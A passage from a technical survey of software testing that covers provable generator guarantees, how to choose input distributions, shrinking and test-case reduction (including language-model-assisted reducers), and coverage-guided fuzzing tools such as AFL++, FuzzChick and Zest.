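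- Entities can belong to groups, which can belong to other groups. In the generator's sparse mode, the expected average number of groups above an entity type grows at most logarithmically with a size setting.
- Expressions can't nest more deeply than a limit that depends on the size settings and on the checks surrounding the expression.

The 27% is 5/18 rounded down, and the theorem applies only to schemas with at least two entity types. If half of all schemas had fewer than two, the theorem would guarantee more than one request environment in only about 14% of all schemas. Lean checks the proof whether a person or a language model wrote it, so the remaining risk is that someone misreads the theorem or proves the wrong one.

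The minimum is still useful because it rules out a generator that nearly always produces the simplest case. Ng and colleagues don't report whether the derived generators find more Cedar bugs than the hand-written one, so the study mainly shows that deriving generators saves effort and gives control over the output.

### Strata

Strata is an intermediate language that verification tools use to prove properties of programs written in other languages, such as Python. For this project, Claude Opus 5.0 wrote the generators of well-typed programs and the proofs about them. The proofs show that the generators are sound and complete under some side conditions, and they bound how often nested statements such as loops appear.

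Ng and colleagues found 37 bugs in this work. Twelve were in the parser and the code that prints programs as text, which only 7 of the 157 properties tested. One test printed a program, parsed the text and checked that the result matched the original. It failed for a function with a type variable named `s`, because the parser read `<s` as a comparison operator. When a program had two nondeterministic branches in a row, another bug silently dropped some of the conditions that Strata was supposed to prove.

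Nine of the 37 bugs were in specifications, and proving the generators correct exposed some of these before any test ran. The proofs also led to a better generator. The original design used one size setting for both nesting depth and the number of statements at each level, and Ng and colleagues' best provable limit on the expected number of loops grew factorially with that setting. After they separated the two, they could prove limits that didn't depend on the size setting. Testers normally use small sizes, so sampling might not have revealed the problem.

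These results support using proofs to improve specifications and generators. They don't show how many of the bugs depended on the distribution, because Ng and colleagues didn't compare the generators with versions that had the same support but different probabilities.

### Choosing a target without knowing the bugs

Tuning and proof both require someone to choose a target distribution, but nobody knows which is best before knowing the bugs. For a bug that occurs only when the input is 31, the best possible stopping probability for `gen_nat` is 1/32, but with that setting each test has only about one chance in 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of catching a bug that occurs only at 1,000. Testers have to use stand-ins for the proportion of bugs found, which Goldstein, Tao and colleagues call a "fantastical measure" of testing because anyone who could calculate it would already know all the bugs.

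If any one of *N* valid inputs might be the only one that fails, a uniform distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee, because it gives each input probability 1/*N* and any other distribution gives some input less. That guarantee is weak when *N* is large, though, and the result depends on what the tester makes equally likely. If every list of up to ten keys from −20 to 20 is equally likely, about 98% of generated lists have exactly ten keys, and the empty list appears about once in 10<sup>16</sup> draws. If every length is equally likely instead, the empty list appears in one test out of 11.

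Maximizing the variety of inputs has the same problem, because entropy, which measures variety, is highest for the uniform distribution. A tester can instead maximize the variety of a feature, as Tjoa and colleagues did for the types of lambda terms. Tuning reduced the share of terms that were either ill-typed or simple true-or-false expressions from 91% to less than 1%. *Do Judge a Test by its Cover* measures variety by combinatorial coverage, which increases when an input includes a new combination of features. Both approaches help only if the bugs depend on the features the tester chose, or on something that varies with them.

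A generator can find bugs faster even when it produces less variety. Tuning the hand-written lambda-term generator cut the number of different valid terms by about four-fifths, but the tuned generator found bugs nearly twice as fast because it produced small terms much more quickly. The tuning also used some knowledge of the bugs. Its target came from an earlier finding that smaller terms worked better on Etna's planted bugs, and Tjoa and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. The same target might do worse on a program whose bugs need large terms.

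Validity is easier to justify as a goal, since a test that fails the precondition can't reveal a violation of the property. But tuning for validity alone produced mostly empty red-black trees, so it is useful only when combined with another aim. Specification entropy combines it with diversity. The best evidence here that this works is the improvement in the three type-driven generators, which had the most room to improve because they started with few different valid inputs.

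Goldstein, Tao and colleagues interviewed five experienced users. Three wanted inputs that resembled real use because they cared most about bugs that users would encounter. Another wanted uniform inputs to make it easier to estimate the chance that a bug remained. With uniform inputs, *p* is the share of valid inputs that fail, which may differ from the failure rate in use.

When none of these aims is clearly right, a tester can mix several distributions. If a generator chooses evenly among three, its *p* for any bug is at least a third of the best one's *p*, so it needs at most about three times as many tests as the best one alone. Suppose `gen_nat` picks a stopping probability of 1/2, 1/32 or 1/1,000 at the start of each draw. It then returns 31 in about 0.4% of draws and 1,000 in about one draw in 8,000, and still returns 0 in more than a sixth of draws.

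## Shrinking a failing input

The first failing input is often hard to read, even when the programmer has chosen the distribution well. A generator's choices don't depend on the bug, so most of the input has nothing to do with the failure. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* shows a typical failing input from a test of search-tree insertion, a tree with 31 nodes, only one of which matters to the bug.

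A shrinker proposes simpler versions of a failing input and checks whether each one still fails, normally by rerunning the original test. The main methods differ in whether they simplify raw text, a structured value or the random choices that produced the value.

### Delta debugging

Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work for any input that is a sequence, such as the characters of a file or a user's actions. They published a fuller account in 2002. Their algorithm, *ddmin*, removes large chunks first:

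1. Split the input into two chunks of about equal size.
2. Test each chunk alone. If one fails, keep only that chunk and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, test the input with each chunk removed in turn. If one of these *complements* fails, keep it and return to step 2 with the remaining chunks.
4. If nothing failed, halve the chunks and return to step 2. If the chunks are already single elements, stop.

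Suppose a program fails on any text that contains both *c* and *f*, and the input is `abcdefgh`. No half or quarter of the input fails on its own. Removing `ab` leaves `cdefgh`, which still fails, and then removing `gh` leaves `cdef`, which also fails. The algorithm then tries removing one character at a time, which eliminates *d* and *e*, and stops at `cf`.

This result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. Zeller compares the definition to Mozilla's rule for people simplifying web pages by hand, which was to continue until removing any more characters hid the bug. In Hildebrandt and Zeller's case study, their tool cut a sequence of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser to 3, and 896 lines of HTML to one.

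A 1-minimal input can still be far from the smallest. Suppose a parser crashes on `xy`, with or without brackets around it, but rejects unbalanced brackets. Then ddmin stops at `(xy)`, because removing either bracket alone makes the parser reject the input instead of crashing. *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes the same difficulty for people who simplify inputs by hand, where deleting either of two separate parts may not work even though deleting both does, and there are far too many combinations to try.

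In *AutoDiDact*, Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026) report an extreme case in which a C program of about 95 KiB crashes the GCC compiler. Delta debugging on the program's bytes ran 232,803 tests and stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace. Their tool reached 151 bytes in 3,023 tests because it first works out the input's structure. To do this, it inserts a space at various positions and reruns the test. A space inside a name usually makes the failure disappear and a space between names doesn't, so the tool can work out where units, such as names, begin and end. It then looks for pairs of units, such as brackets, that it can add or remove only together.

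This method found a usable separator in 75 of 125 inputs. On those 75, its results were 83% smaller than those of byte-level delta debugging, and it ran 37% fewer tests. For inputs under 1 KiB, its results were only 30% smaller, and it ran 79% more tests.

### Type-based shrinking

QuickCheck simplifies values instead of text. Each type has a function that takes a value and returns a list of simpler candidates. An integer yields smaller integers, and a list yields shorter lists and lists with one element simplified. QuickCheck tests the candidates in order until one fails, then repeats the process with that candidate. It stops when none of the candidates fail. The search never backtracks, so the order of the candidates affects the result.

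The shrinking function takes only the value, with no information about how the generator produced it. This causes trouble when a test has a precondition. The following function takes a sorted list of times at which events happened and computes a rate from each gap:

```python
def rates(times):
    return [1 / (b - a) for a, b in zip(times, times[1:])]

def prop_rates_positive(times):
    assume(times == sorted(times))
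    assert all(r > 0 for r in rates(times))
```

`rates` divides by zero if two events happen at the same time. Suppose the first failing input is [3, 7, 7, 12]. A shrinker that uses QuickCheck's order for lists tries [], [7, 12] and [3, 7], which all pass, and then [7, 7, 12], which fails. From there, it soon reaches [7, 7].

The shrinker then has nine candidates left. The empty list and [7], which comes up twice, pass. So do [0, 7], [4, 7] and [6, 7], because their times differ. The other three, [7, 0], [7, 4] and [7, 6], are out of order, so the precondition excludes them. The shrinker therefore reports [7, 7]. The simpler list [0, 0] also fails, but the shrinker would have to change both numbers at once to reach it.

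A programmer whose generator produces only sorted lists might reasonably leave out the `assume` line. The shrinker would then accept [7, 0], because its rate is negative and the assertion fails, even though `rates` was never meant to handle unsorted lists. Here the next step happens to reach [0, 0], which is valid, but a search can also end at an invalid input. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, found this in a benchmark on heaps. Much of the reducer SmartCheck's good performance there came from quickly reaching small, invalid heaps, so MacIver and Donaldson added a precondition before comparing tools.

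### Integrated shrinking

The Haskell library Hedgehog builds shrinking into the generator. Running a generator produces a tree with the test input at the root. Each node's children are simpler candidates, and the library computes only the branches that the search visits. When a programmer combines generators, the library also combines their trees. If a generator draws numbers from 5 to 10, its candidates stay in that range, and the programmer doesn't have to write a separate shrinking function.

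This works less well when one random choice depends on another. Suppose a generator draws a length and then that many elements. The search through the tree tries shorter lengths first, and once it starts simplifying the elements, it can't return to the length. MacIver and Donaldson say that such generators shrink poorly in practice, and that the only remedy is a custom shrinker.

### Choice-based shrinking

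Hypothesis records the sequence of random choices that a generator made and shrinks that sequence. It tests each edited sequence by running the generator again with those choices in place of random ones. It ranks shorter sequences ahead of longer ones, and between two of equal length, it ranks first the one with the smaller value at the first position where they differ. MacIver and Donaldson call this *shortlex* order.

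Here is a generator of sorted lists for the property above:

```python
def gen_times():
    times, now = [], 0
    while randint(0, 1) == 1:     # 1 means "add another"
        now += randint(0, 10)     # gap since the last time
        times.append(now)
    return times
```

A successful series of steps from the same failing list could be:

| Change | Choices | Resulting list |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | 1 3 1 4 1 0 1 5 0 | [3, 7, 7, 12] |
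| delete the first "1 3" | 1 4 1 0 1 5 0 | [4, 4, 9] |
| delete "1 5" | 1 4 1 0 0 | [4, 4] |
| lower 4 to 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | [0, 0] |

Some other attempts don't help. For example, deleting "1 4" after the first step gives [0, 5], which passes. But every list the generator returns is sorted, because the gaps are never negative. A sequence is unusable only if it runs out before the generator has finished. Lowering one gap also lowers all later times by the same amount, which is how the search reaches [0, 0].

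The guarantee covers only the constraints that the generator itself enforces. If `gen_times` drew unsorted lists and relied on `assume` to reject them, replaying edited choices would produce unsorted lists too.

Hypothesis also has to find useful edits among a very large number of possible ones, so it records where each part of the generator starts and finishes drawing, and tries deleting or zeroing the stretch between those points. In a tree generator, each stretch corresponds to one subtree, so the number of such edits grows linearly with the size of the tree. Without these recorded boundaries, it would grow with the cube of the size.

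### How the generator affects the result

Choice-based shrinking works through the generator, so the same list can shrink differently under two generators. If `gen_times` drew the times independently and sorted them, [7, 7] would come from two separate draws of 7. The shrinker would have to lower both together, as in the type-based example.

Hypothesis's list generator chooses before each element whether to continue, as `gen_times` does, so a shrinker can delete an element by deleting one stretch of choices. If a generator draws the length first, the shrinker must both reduce the length and delete the element's choices further along. The number of possible pairs of edits grows with the square of the length. Hypothesis tries these pairs because users often write generators this way, but the search is slow.

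Hypothesis uses a nonstandard encoding for floating-point numbers so that nonzero values shrink towards 1.0. In the standard binary encoding, they would shrink towards about 5 × 10<sup>−324</sup>, which would make almost any bug look like a rounding problem.

### Comparing reducers

MacIver and Donaldson collected 200 failing inputs each from Csmith, whose C programs exposed bugs in old compilers, and from a generator whose Python programs exposed bugs in a code formatter. They compared Hypothesis with Picire, an implementation of delta debugging, and with C-Reduce, a specialised reducer for C. The table gives mean sizes in bytes, after standard formatting, and the mean number of times each reducer ran the program under test.

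| Reducer | C: size | C: runs | Python: size | Python: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,964 | – | 417 | – |
| C-Reduce | 120 | 3,968 | 71 | 863 |
| Picire | 345 | 3,139 | 76 | 529 |
| Hypothesis | 812 | 762 | 72 | 1,285 |

For Python, the differences in size are too small to be significant. For C, Hypothesis did much worse, partly because it can return only programs that Csmith could have written, and the smallest of those is about 410 bytes, nearly all of it fixed text. But its results have no undefined behaviour, whereas the other two reducers needed an extra check for this whenever the bug wasn't a crash. The experiment also covered only short choice sequences. Without that limit, about 98% of the Csmith programs that exposed bugs would have been too long to include.

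*Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction* (2024) describes a method that shrinks a record of the generator's execution, and reports better results than Hypothesis on Hypothesis's own benchmarks.

*Evaluating Shrinking* compared QuickCheck and Hedgehog with Falsify, a Haskell library that shrinks recorded random samples much as Hypothesis does. It used Etna's planted bugs and measured how many edits separated each shrunk input from the smallest failing input that an exhaustive search found. With generators that build only valid inputs, QuickCheck came closest on search trees, red-black trees and System F with subtyping, while Falsify did better on the simply typed lambda calculus. QuickCheck was also usually the fastest.

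This result is surprising, since QuickCheck's shrinker can propose invalid inputs. With these generators, only 5–12% of its candidates still failed, compared with 26–56% of Hedgehog's. Falsify's rate was just 2–3%, so building validity into the shrinker doesn't ensure an efficient search. The programs under test ran very quickly, so wasted candidates took little time. If each test took a second, Hedgehog's higher rate would matter more. The generators also came from QuickCheck versions, and counting edits may favour shrinkers that edit the value directly. The study didn't measure how long people took to debug the results, which shrinking is supposed to reduce.

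Shrinking removed a median of only 3 to 9 edits with generators that filter out invalid inputs, compared with 18 to 98 with generators that build valid ones. Large inputs rarely pass the filter, so the first failing input was already small.

### Reducers that use language models

Some simplifications require understanding what the program does. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a C program that Perses, a syntax-based reducer, had cut to 109 tokens. A language model detected that one field always held the nonzero constant 165, which made a condition testing that field redundant. After this and several other changes, 49 tokens remained, compared with 68 for C-Reduce.

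The tool runs Perses first. The model then proposes one edit at a time and gives a reason for each, and ordinary code runs the failure check on every candidate. The model may temporarily make the program larger if this could allow a bigger reduction later. After each case, a second agent turns successful edits into reusable rules that run without a model.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the tool reduced 30 C programs to an average of 82 tokens, 20 Rust programs to 118 and 10 JavaScript programs to 23. These results are 36–39% smaller than those of the best existing reducer for each language. Each case cost about 5.5 cents. The C programs took 45 minutes on average, compared with 104 for C-Reduce. On one C program, however, the tool left 148 tokens and C-Reduce left 78.

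Code checks every candidate, so a mistaken argument from the model wastes a test but can't produce a reduced program that no longer fails. If the check is too loose, the reduced program can still fail for a different reason than the original. *Scythe* (2026) also adds semantic knowledge, using a front end that works with existing reducers without changing them.

### Local minima

All these methods can stop at a *local minimum*, a failing input that the shrinker's edits can't improve even though a simpler one exists. MacIver (2020) discusses a test that mixes three integers in a loop of multiplications and additions and fails if the result ends in the digits 09. On different runs, Hypothesis reported (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354). The second is probably the simplest. Small changes to the integers scramble the final digits, so no path of failing inputs leads reliably from one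 of these to another. MacIver concluded that he couldn't fix this by improving the shrinker.

Most programs aren't this chaotic, but a complicated result doesn't prove that the bug requires a complicated input. Running the test again with another seed gives the shrinker a new starting point.

### Slipping to another bug

If a program has several bugs, shrinking an input that triggers one bug can produce an input that triggers another. Testers call this *slippage*. Holmes, Groce and Alipour (2016) warn in *Mitigating (and exploiting) test reduction slippage* that it can turn a test that detects a subtle and critical fault into one that detects a trivial fault.

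Suppose a parser has one bug that crashes it on the empty string and another that crashes it on certain long strings. QuickCheck's list shrinker tries the empty list first, so any long string that triggers the second bug shrinks in one step to the empty string, which triggers the first bug instead.

Slippage makes rare bugs even harder to see. Suppose one bug causes 9% of tests to fail and another causes a different 1% to fail. The rare bug then causes the first failure in 10% of failing runs. If shrinking slips to the common bug in 80% of those runs, the programmer sees the rare bug in only 2% of failing runs. It may stay hidden until someone fixes the common one.

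The usual remedy is a stricter check that accepts a candidate only if it fails in the same way. *Reducing Compiler and Interpreter Bugs* recommends different criteria for different failures. For a compiler crash, the check should require the same message, signal or pattern of function calls. For wrong compiled code, it should test whether two configurations produce different output. In another experiment, on SymPy, MacIver and Donaldson required the same type of exception on the same line.

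Such a criterion can be too strict or too loose. If the crash message contains a variable's name, requiring the exact message prevents the reducer from shortening that name. Matching only the exception type and line is too loose when different bugs fail at the same assertion, as many do in property-based testing. For example, the duplicate-key bug in `insert` and the signed-byte bug can both produce a tree that fails `assert is_valid(...)`.

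A tool can also keep the other failures it encounters. Hypothesis' *When multiple bugs attack* describes how the library separately shrinks the failing input for each bug it has found, repeating this until all are fully shrunk. Slippage then becomes an extra way to find bugs, since a candidate that fails differently adds another bug to the report.

### Reading a shrunk input

Shrinking can make a bug look less serious than it is. It simplifies the input without regard to the size of the error, and often ends just past the test's limit. Hypothesis' *The Threshold Problem* describes a test that allowed a numerical error of up to 0.5. Hypothesis reported a case with an error of 0.500001, which looked like harmless rounding, but the same bug might produce an error of 1,000 on other inputs. A programmer can check this by raising the limit and rerunning the test.

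A shrunk input may also suggest the wrong cause. `rates` fails on any repeated time, but someone who sees [0, 0] might guess that it mishandles zero and add a special case for it. A tool can help by changing parts of the shrunk input and reporting which changes preserve the failure. Here, the failure disappears if either zero is changed alone, but remains if both are changed to the same number. SmartCheck, presented in 2014, was designed to generalise counterexamples as well as reduce them, and Hypothesis can mark arguments that it was able to vary freely.

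### What happens before the first failure

Shrinking begins only after a test has failed, so it doesn't change *p* or the chance that a given number of tests finds a bug. But if support for shrinking slows down generation, fewer tests run in a fixed time, which can lower the chance of finding a bug in that time. With *p* = 0.001, running 500 tests instead of 1,000 cuts that chance from 63% to 39%. *Evaluating Shrinking* found that QuickCheck was usually faster than Hedgehog and Falsify at both finding bugs and shrinking, though the programs tested were so small that the library's own running time made up a larger share of the total than it would in most projects. The paper argues that a library shouldn't slow down bug finding to improve shrinking, because time spent simplifying a known failure is more certain to be useful than time spent looking for a bug that may not exist.

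## Coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer searches for a failing input by editing inputs that pass, whereas a shrinker edits an input that already fails. The fuzzer uses code coverage to choose which passing inputs to edit further. If an input makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it and makes new inputs from it.

### The fuzzing loop

Michał Zalewski released AFL, the tool that made this method popular, in 2013. Its successor AFL++ dates from 2020. Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe the main loop of AFL++, which works roughly as follows:

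1. Start with a *corpus*, a collection of saved inputs. The first ones are usually examples that a person wrote.
2. Pick an input from the corpus. AFL++ favours small inputs and those it has picked less often.
3. Decide how many new inputs to make from it, from 16 to many thousands. Fuzzing researchers call this number the input's *energy*.
4. Make each new input by applying between 2 and 16 random changes in a row. AFL++ has 32 kinds of change, such as flipping a bit, adding a small number to a byte, deleting a block or copying in a block from another saved input.
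5. Run the program on the new input. The program contains *instrumentation*, extra code that the compiler inserted to count how often a run takes each branch.
6. If the program crashes, save the input for a person to examine.
7. If the run took a new branch, or took a known branch an unusual number of times, add the input to the corpus. Otherwise, discard it. When the energy runs out, return to step 2.

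The counts in step 7 let the fuzzer detect progress inside loops, where a longer run executes the same lines more often. AFL groups the counts into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on) and saves an input only if it produces a count in a new range. Without the ranges, inputs that run a loop 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 times would all enter the corpus, although they test much the same thing.

### A four-byte header

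Many file formats start with a fixed sequence of bytes, and a program rejects any file that lacks it. stevana (2024), in *Coverage-guided property-based testing*, explains the value of feedback with a program that crashes if its input starts with "bad!". The tutorial *Greybox Fuzzing* uses a similar program. In Python it could be:

```python
def parse(data):
    if data[0] == ord("b"):
        if data[1] == ord("a"):
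            if data[2] == ord("d"):
                if data[3] == ord("!"):
                    raise RuntimeError
```

If a generator draws four bytes uniformly, *p* is 1/2<sup>32</sup>, or about one in 4.3 billion. At 10,000 tests per second, the crash would take five days to find on average.

Suppose a fuzzer starts with `AAAA`, and each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value. It puts a *b* in the first position with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. The resulting input, `bAAA`, gets past the first `if`, so the fuzzer saves it. Reaching `baAA` from there takes another 1,024 mutations on average, and so on. If the fuzzer always works on its newest input, it needs about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tests to reach the crash. If it picks evenly among all its saved inputs, the four stages take 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 tests, for a total of 10,240, which takes about one second.

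AFL++ uses more varied mutations than this, so its actual numbers will differ. But guided search's advantage grows quickly with the length of the header, because each extra byte makes blind search 256 times as long and adds only a few thousand tests to guided search.

### One comparison instead of four

Programs often check such a header in one step, by reading the four bytes as a 32-bit integer:

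```python
def parse_fast(data):
    if int.from_bytes(data[:4], "big") == 0x62616421:   # "bad!"
        raise RuntimeError
```

Here `badA` runs the same code as `AAAA`, so the fuzzer doesn't save it and must get all four bytes right at once, which again takes billions of tests.

Fuzzers have several ways around this. The compiler can split the comparison into four single-byte comparisons, which restores the intermediate steps but slows the program. The instrumentation can also log the two values that the program compares. For the input `AAAA`, the log contains `AAAA` and `bad!`. The fuzzer finds the first value in the input, replaces it with the second and triggers the crash within a few tests. A tester can also supply a dictionary of useful byte sequences, such as file headers. Four of the 32 changes in AFL++ insert dictionary entries, and two of them use a dictionary that the tool builds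 automatically.

Logged operands help only if the compared value appears in the input in a recognisable form, as a stored checksum often does. The program computes the right checksum and compares it with the stored one, so the fuzzer can copy the computed value into the file, although it has to do so again after later mutations. If the program hashes the whole input and compares the hash with a constant, the input contains no value to replace. Splitting the comparison doesn't help much, since almost any change to the input also changes the hash bytes that already matched.

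### A distribution that changes during the run

In the first version of `parse`, the chance of triggering the crash depends on what the fuzzer has already found. While the corpus contains only `AAAA`, changing a single byte can't produce `bad!`, so *p* is 0. Once the fuzzer is working on `badA`, *p* is 1 in 1,024. Because *p* changes during the run, the detection formula and the 3/*n* bound don't apply. If a fuzzer runs a million tests on `parse_fast` without getting past the comparison, the million passes provide no evidence about the code after it.

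Coverage guidance therefore partly replaces the tester's choice of distribution, but it works only where progress towards a bug produces new branches or new branch counts. The duplicate-key bug in `insert` gives it little to follow, because the faulty version sends an equal key through the same branch as a larger one, so an input that repeats a key reaches no new code in `insert`. A fuzzer would still find this bug easily if the harness checks `is_valid(tree)`, but more because of its mutations than its coverage feedback. One of the mutations in AFL++ copies a block of the input to another position, which repeats keys.

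Feedback can also come from sources other than branches, such as labels that the tester defines. Property-testing tools already count inputs by label, and stevana uses this feature to add guidance to the first version of QuickCheck in about 35 lines. For `parse_fast`, a tester could label each input with the number of correct header bytes. If the tool saved inputs with new labels, it would count `badA` as progress even though `parse_fast` checks the header in a single comparison.

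The fuzzer's other settings also affect the distribution of test inputs. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury observed that most of the inputs a fuzzer generates follow the same few paths through the program. They model fuzzing using the probability that mutating an input on one path produces an input on another. For example, mutating `AAAA` produces `bAAA` with probability 1 in 1,024, so the fuzzer needs 1,024 mutations on average to make that step. Their strategies generate more mutations from inputs on rarely used paths, and they explored significantly more paths with the same number of tests.

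Kitsios and colleagues studied the order of mutations. AFL++ gives each kind of mutation a fixed probability, regardless of which mutations came before it. They ran it on 13 programs with two mutations per input and counted how often each ordered pair produced new coverage. Some pairs did better or worse than expected from how each mutation performed separately. Their fuzzer, MuoFuzz, learns which mutation is most likely to produce new coverage after the previous one. Compared with AFL++ and MOPT, which adjusts the probability of each mutation separately, MuoFuzz covered the most code in 10 of the 13 programs. On a separate collection of programs with known bugs, it found four bugs that AFL++ missed.

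### FuzzChick: mutating typed values

Byte-level mutations suit programs that read files, but a property usually takes typed values such as trees. Flipping a bit in a stored tree may well produce something that isn't a tree. *Coverage Guided, Property Based Testing* (Lampropoulos, Hicks and Pierce, 2019) introduced FuzzChick, an extension of QuickChick that adapts the fuzzing loop to typed values.

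FuzzChick derives mutations from the definition of a data type. For a tree, it can change a key, mutate a subtree, or replace the whole tree with one of its subtrees or a leaf. It can also turn a leaf into a branch with newly generated subtrees. The result always has the right type, though it may fail the property's precondition. Unlike AFL, FuzzChick can't combine parts of different saved inputs.

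FuzzChick instruments the precondition as well as the program, so it can save inputs that are nearly valid. Lampropoulos and colleagues give the example of a property that requires a sorted list. If the generator produces [1, 3, 2, 4], the sortedness check stops at the 2. A mutation to [1, 3, 0, 4] makes the check stop at the same place, so FuzzChick discards the list. With [1, 3, 5, 4], the check makes one more comparison. Because this higher count is new, FuzzChick saves the list and mutates it further. It can therefore build a sorted list in steps instead of having to produce the whole list at once, as a random generator would.

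FuzzChick keeps valid and invalid inputs in separate queues. It uses the valid ones first because their mutants are more likely to be valid, and it gives each invalid input only a third as much energy. When it runs out of promising inputs, it draws a new one from an ordinary random generator, so the tester doesn't have to supply a starting corpus.

### FuzzChick's results

Lampropoulos and colleagues tested FuzzChick on two simulated machines that, like the one in Etna, must protect secret data. The simpler machine uses a stack, and the more realistic one uses registers. They planted bugs by weakening the machines' security rules one at a time and measured the average time, over five runs, to find each bug.

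The precondition requires that two stack-machine states agree on all public data and can both take a step. QuickChick's derived generator met it in only about 5,000 of 200 million pairs, or one in 40,000. The comparison also included a version of QuickChick that works like Crowbar, in which AFL mutates the bytes that the generator uses as random choices.

| Method | Stack machine: bugs found | Tests per second | Register machine: bugs found | Tests per second |
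|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived generator, random | 8 of 20 | 81,905 | 5 of 33 | 3,907 |
| Derived generator, AFL | 2 of 20 | 16,511 | 0 of 33 | 96 |
| FuzzChick | 19 of 20 | 25,193 | 29 of 33 | 4,991 |
| Hand-written generator, random | 20 of 20 | 69,634 | 33 of 33 | 7,660 |

The time limit was one hour for the stack machine. For the register machine, it was eight hours for the two fuzzers and about four for the derived generator. This difference hardly matters, since FuzzChick found 27 of its 29 bugs in under four hours on average.

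On the stack machine, FuzzChick ran less than a third as many tests per second as plain random testing, but its tests were much better at finding bugs. FuzzChick found the first bug in 2.5 seconds on average, while random testing took 66. At the speeds in the table, that is about 63,000 tests compared with 5.4 million. For the twelfth bug, FuzzChick needed about 10 million tests and random testing about 29 million, but FuzzChick was slightly slower (389 seconds against 351) because each test took longer.

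Some of the improvement comes from the generator and mutations rather than coverage feedback. For the stack machine, Lampropoulos and colleagues gave FuzzChick a three-line generator that produces one state and returns it twice, so each pair starts out identical and mutations introduce the differences. Random testing with this generator would find nothing, because the two states would never differ. The experiment didn't test the same generator and mutations without feedback, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

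The hand-written generators found every bug in under 0.7 seconds, but they were almost 1,000 lines long and took most of a person-year to develop. FuzzChick's advantage over simple random generation varies between problems. In Keles and colleagues' later comparison, Rocq's fuzzer did slightly worse than plain type-driven generation on red-black trees.

### Fuzzing the choices behind a generator

FuzzChick needs mutations for every data type. Crowbar avoids this by leaving the generator unchanged and mutating its random choices, and *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (2018) applies the same idea to Java. Zest is part of JQF, a framework that connects QuickCheck-style generators with coverage-guided fuzzing. Hypothesis similarly replays edited choices to shrink an input, but Zest does so to look for failures.

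Ordinary fuzzers find most of their bugs in the code that checks an input's syntax, because most mutated files are malformed and are rejected there. Zest is designed to test later stages, such as the part of a compiler that runs after parsing. It gives the generator a stored sequence of bytes in place of random numbers. The same bytes always produce the same input, so the fuzzer can save a sequence, change a byte and run the generator again. The generator produces an input with the right structure from any bytes. Zest records each input's coverage and whether the input was valid, and it can favour valid inputs when choosing what to mutate.

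Here is a tree generator of this kind, adapted from one in Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), *The Havoc Paradox in Generator-Based Fuzzing (Registered Report)*:

```python
def gen_node(data):                   # data yields one byte at a time
    left = gen_node(data) if next(data) % 2 else None
    right = gen_node(data) if next(data) % 2 else None
    return (left, next(data), right)
```

For each node, the generator reads a byte to decide whether there is a left subtree and another to decide whether there is a right one. An odd byte means yes. It reads the key last. Changing a single byte can have very different effects:

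| Change | Bytes | Resulting tree |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | 1 1 0 0 4 0 3 1 0 0 2 1 | root 1; on its left 3, with 4 below it; on its right 2 |
| fifth byte from 4 to 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 3 1 0 0 2 1 | the same tree with 1 in place of 4 |
| first byte from 1 to 0 | 0 1 0 0 4 0 3 1 0 0 2 1 | root 0; on its right 4 |

The last change should have removed only the left subtree, but it also makes the generator read every later byte for a different purpose. The byte that gave the left child its own left child now gives the root a right child, the 4 moves there, and the last six bytes go unused. Li and colleagues call this the *havoc effect*, in which a small change to the bytes causes a large, destructive change to the input. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026), a paper on generators written by language models, also describes the effect as undermining the gradual exploration that coverage guidance relies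 on.

### The havoc paradox

Several tools are designed to keep such changes local. EI, another mode of JQF, stores each byte with the point in the generator's execution where it was used, such as "the key of the root's right child". If the first byte of the example becomes 0, EI removes the left subtree and leaves the root's key and right child unchanged. With BeDivFuzz, the programmer marks which choices affect structure and which only set values, so that the tool can change the values alone. Zeugma combines two saved inputs by exchanging stretches of bytes that the same generator function consumed, for example to replace one subtree with another.

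Li and colleagues first compared Zest and EI on two small functions that reach an error if a tree's root has no children. One function checks the left child first and the other checks the right. The researchers gave each fuzzer a million attempts and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. EI always found the error in both functions. Zest always found it in the function that checks the left child first, but in only 79% of the repetitions for the other function.

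Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the bytes. The generator makes the left subtree first, so a fuzzer that has removed the left child can change the right child without affecting the left. A fuzzer that has removed the right child first may undo that removal when it changes the earlier byte for the left child. In the example tree, removing the left child this way creates a new right child.

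A similar case arose in Closure, a JavaScript compiler. One part of Closure estimates the cost of a function, but only if the program passes that function to a later call. To reach the code in this part that handles `if` statements, a fuzzer has to add an `if` to the function and keep the later call. EI did this in 24-hour runs. Zest did not, because adding the statement changed how the generator read the later bytes, and the call disappeared.

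To see how common such jumps are, Li and colleagues measured how much each mutation changed the text of the generated input in seven Java programs. For Closure and Rhino, another JavaScript compiler, Zest's mutations tended to change either very little of the text or a great deal of it. EI made smaller changes than Zest in all seven programs. It also wasted fewer tests on mutations that changed nothing. In `gen_node`, for instance, changing a byte from 1 to 3 has no effect if the byte only determines whether a subtree exists, since both numbers are odd.

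Smaller changes were not always better, though. For Gson and Jackson, which read JSON data, large changes were more common among the inputs that Zest saved for new coverage than among all its inputs. In 20 runs of 24 hours each on Closure, EI covered an average of 24,252 branches and Zest 24,203, which is not a significant difference. Both versions of BeDivFuzz covered significantly fewer. Zeugma covered significantly more, with 24,990, but it also ran almost twice as many inputs, partly because it uses a faster framework, so its lead may have little to do with how it mutates inputs.

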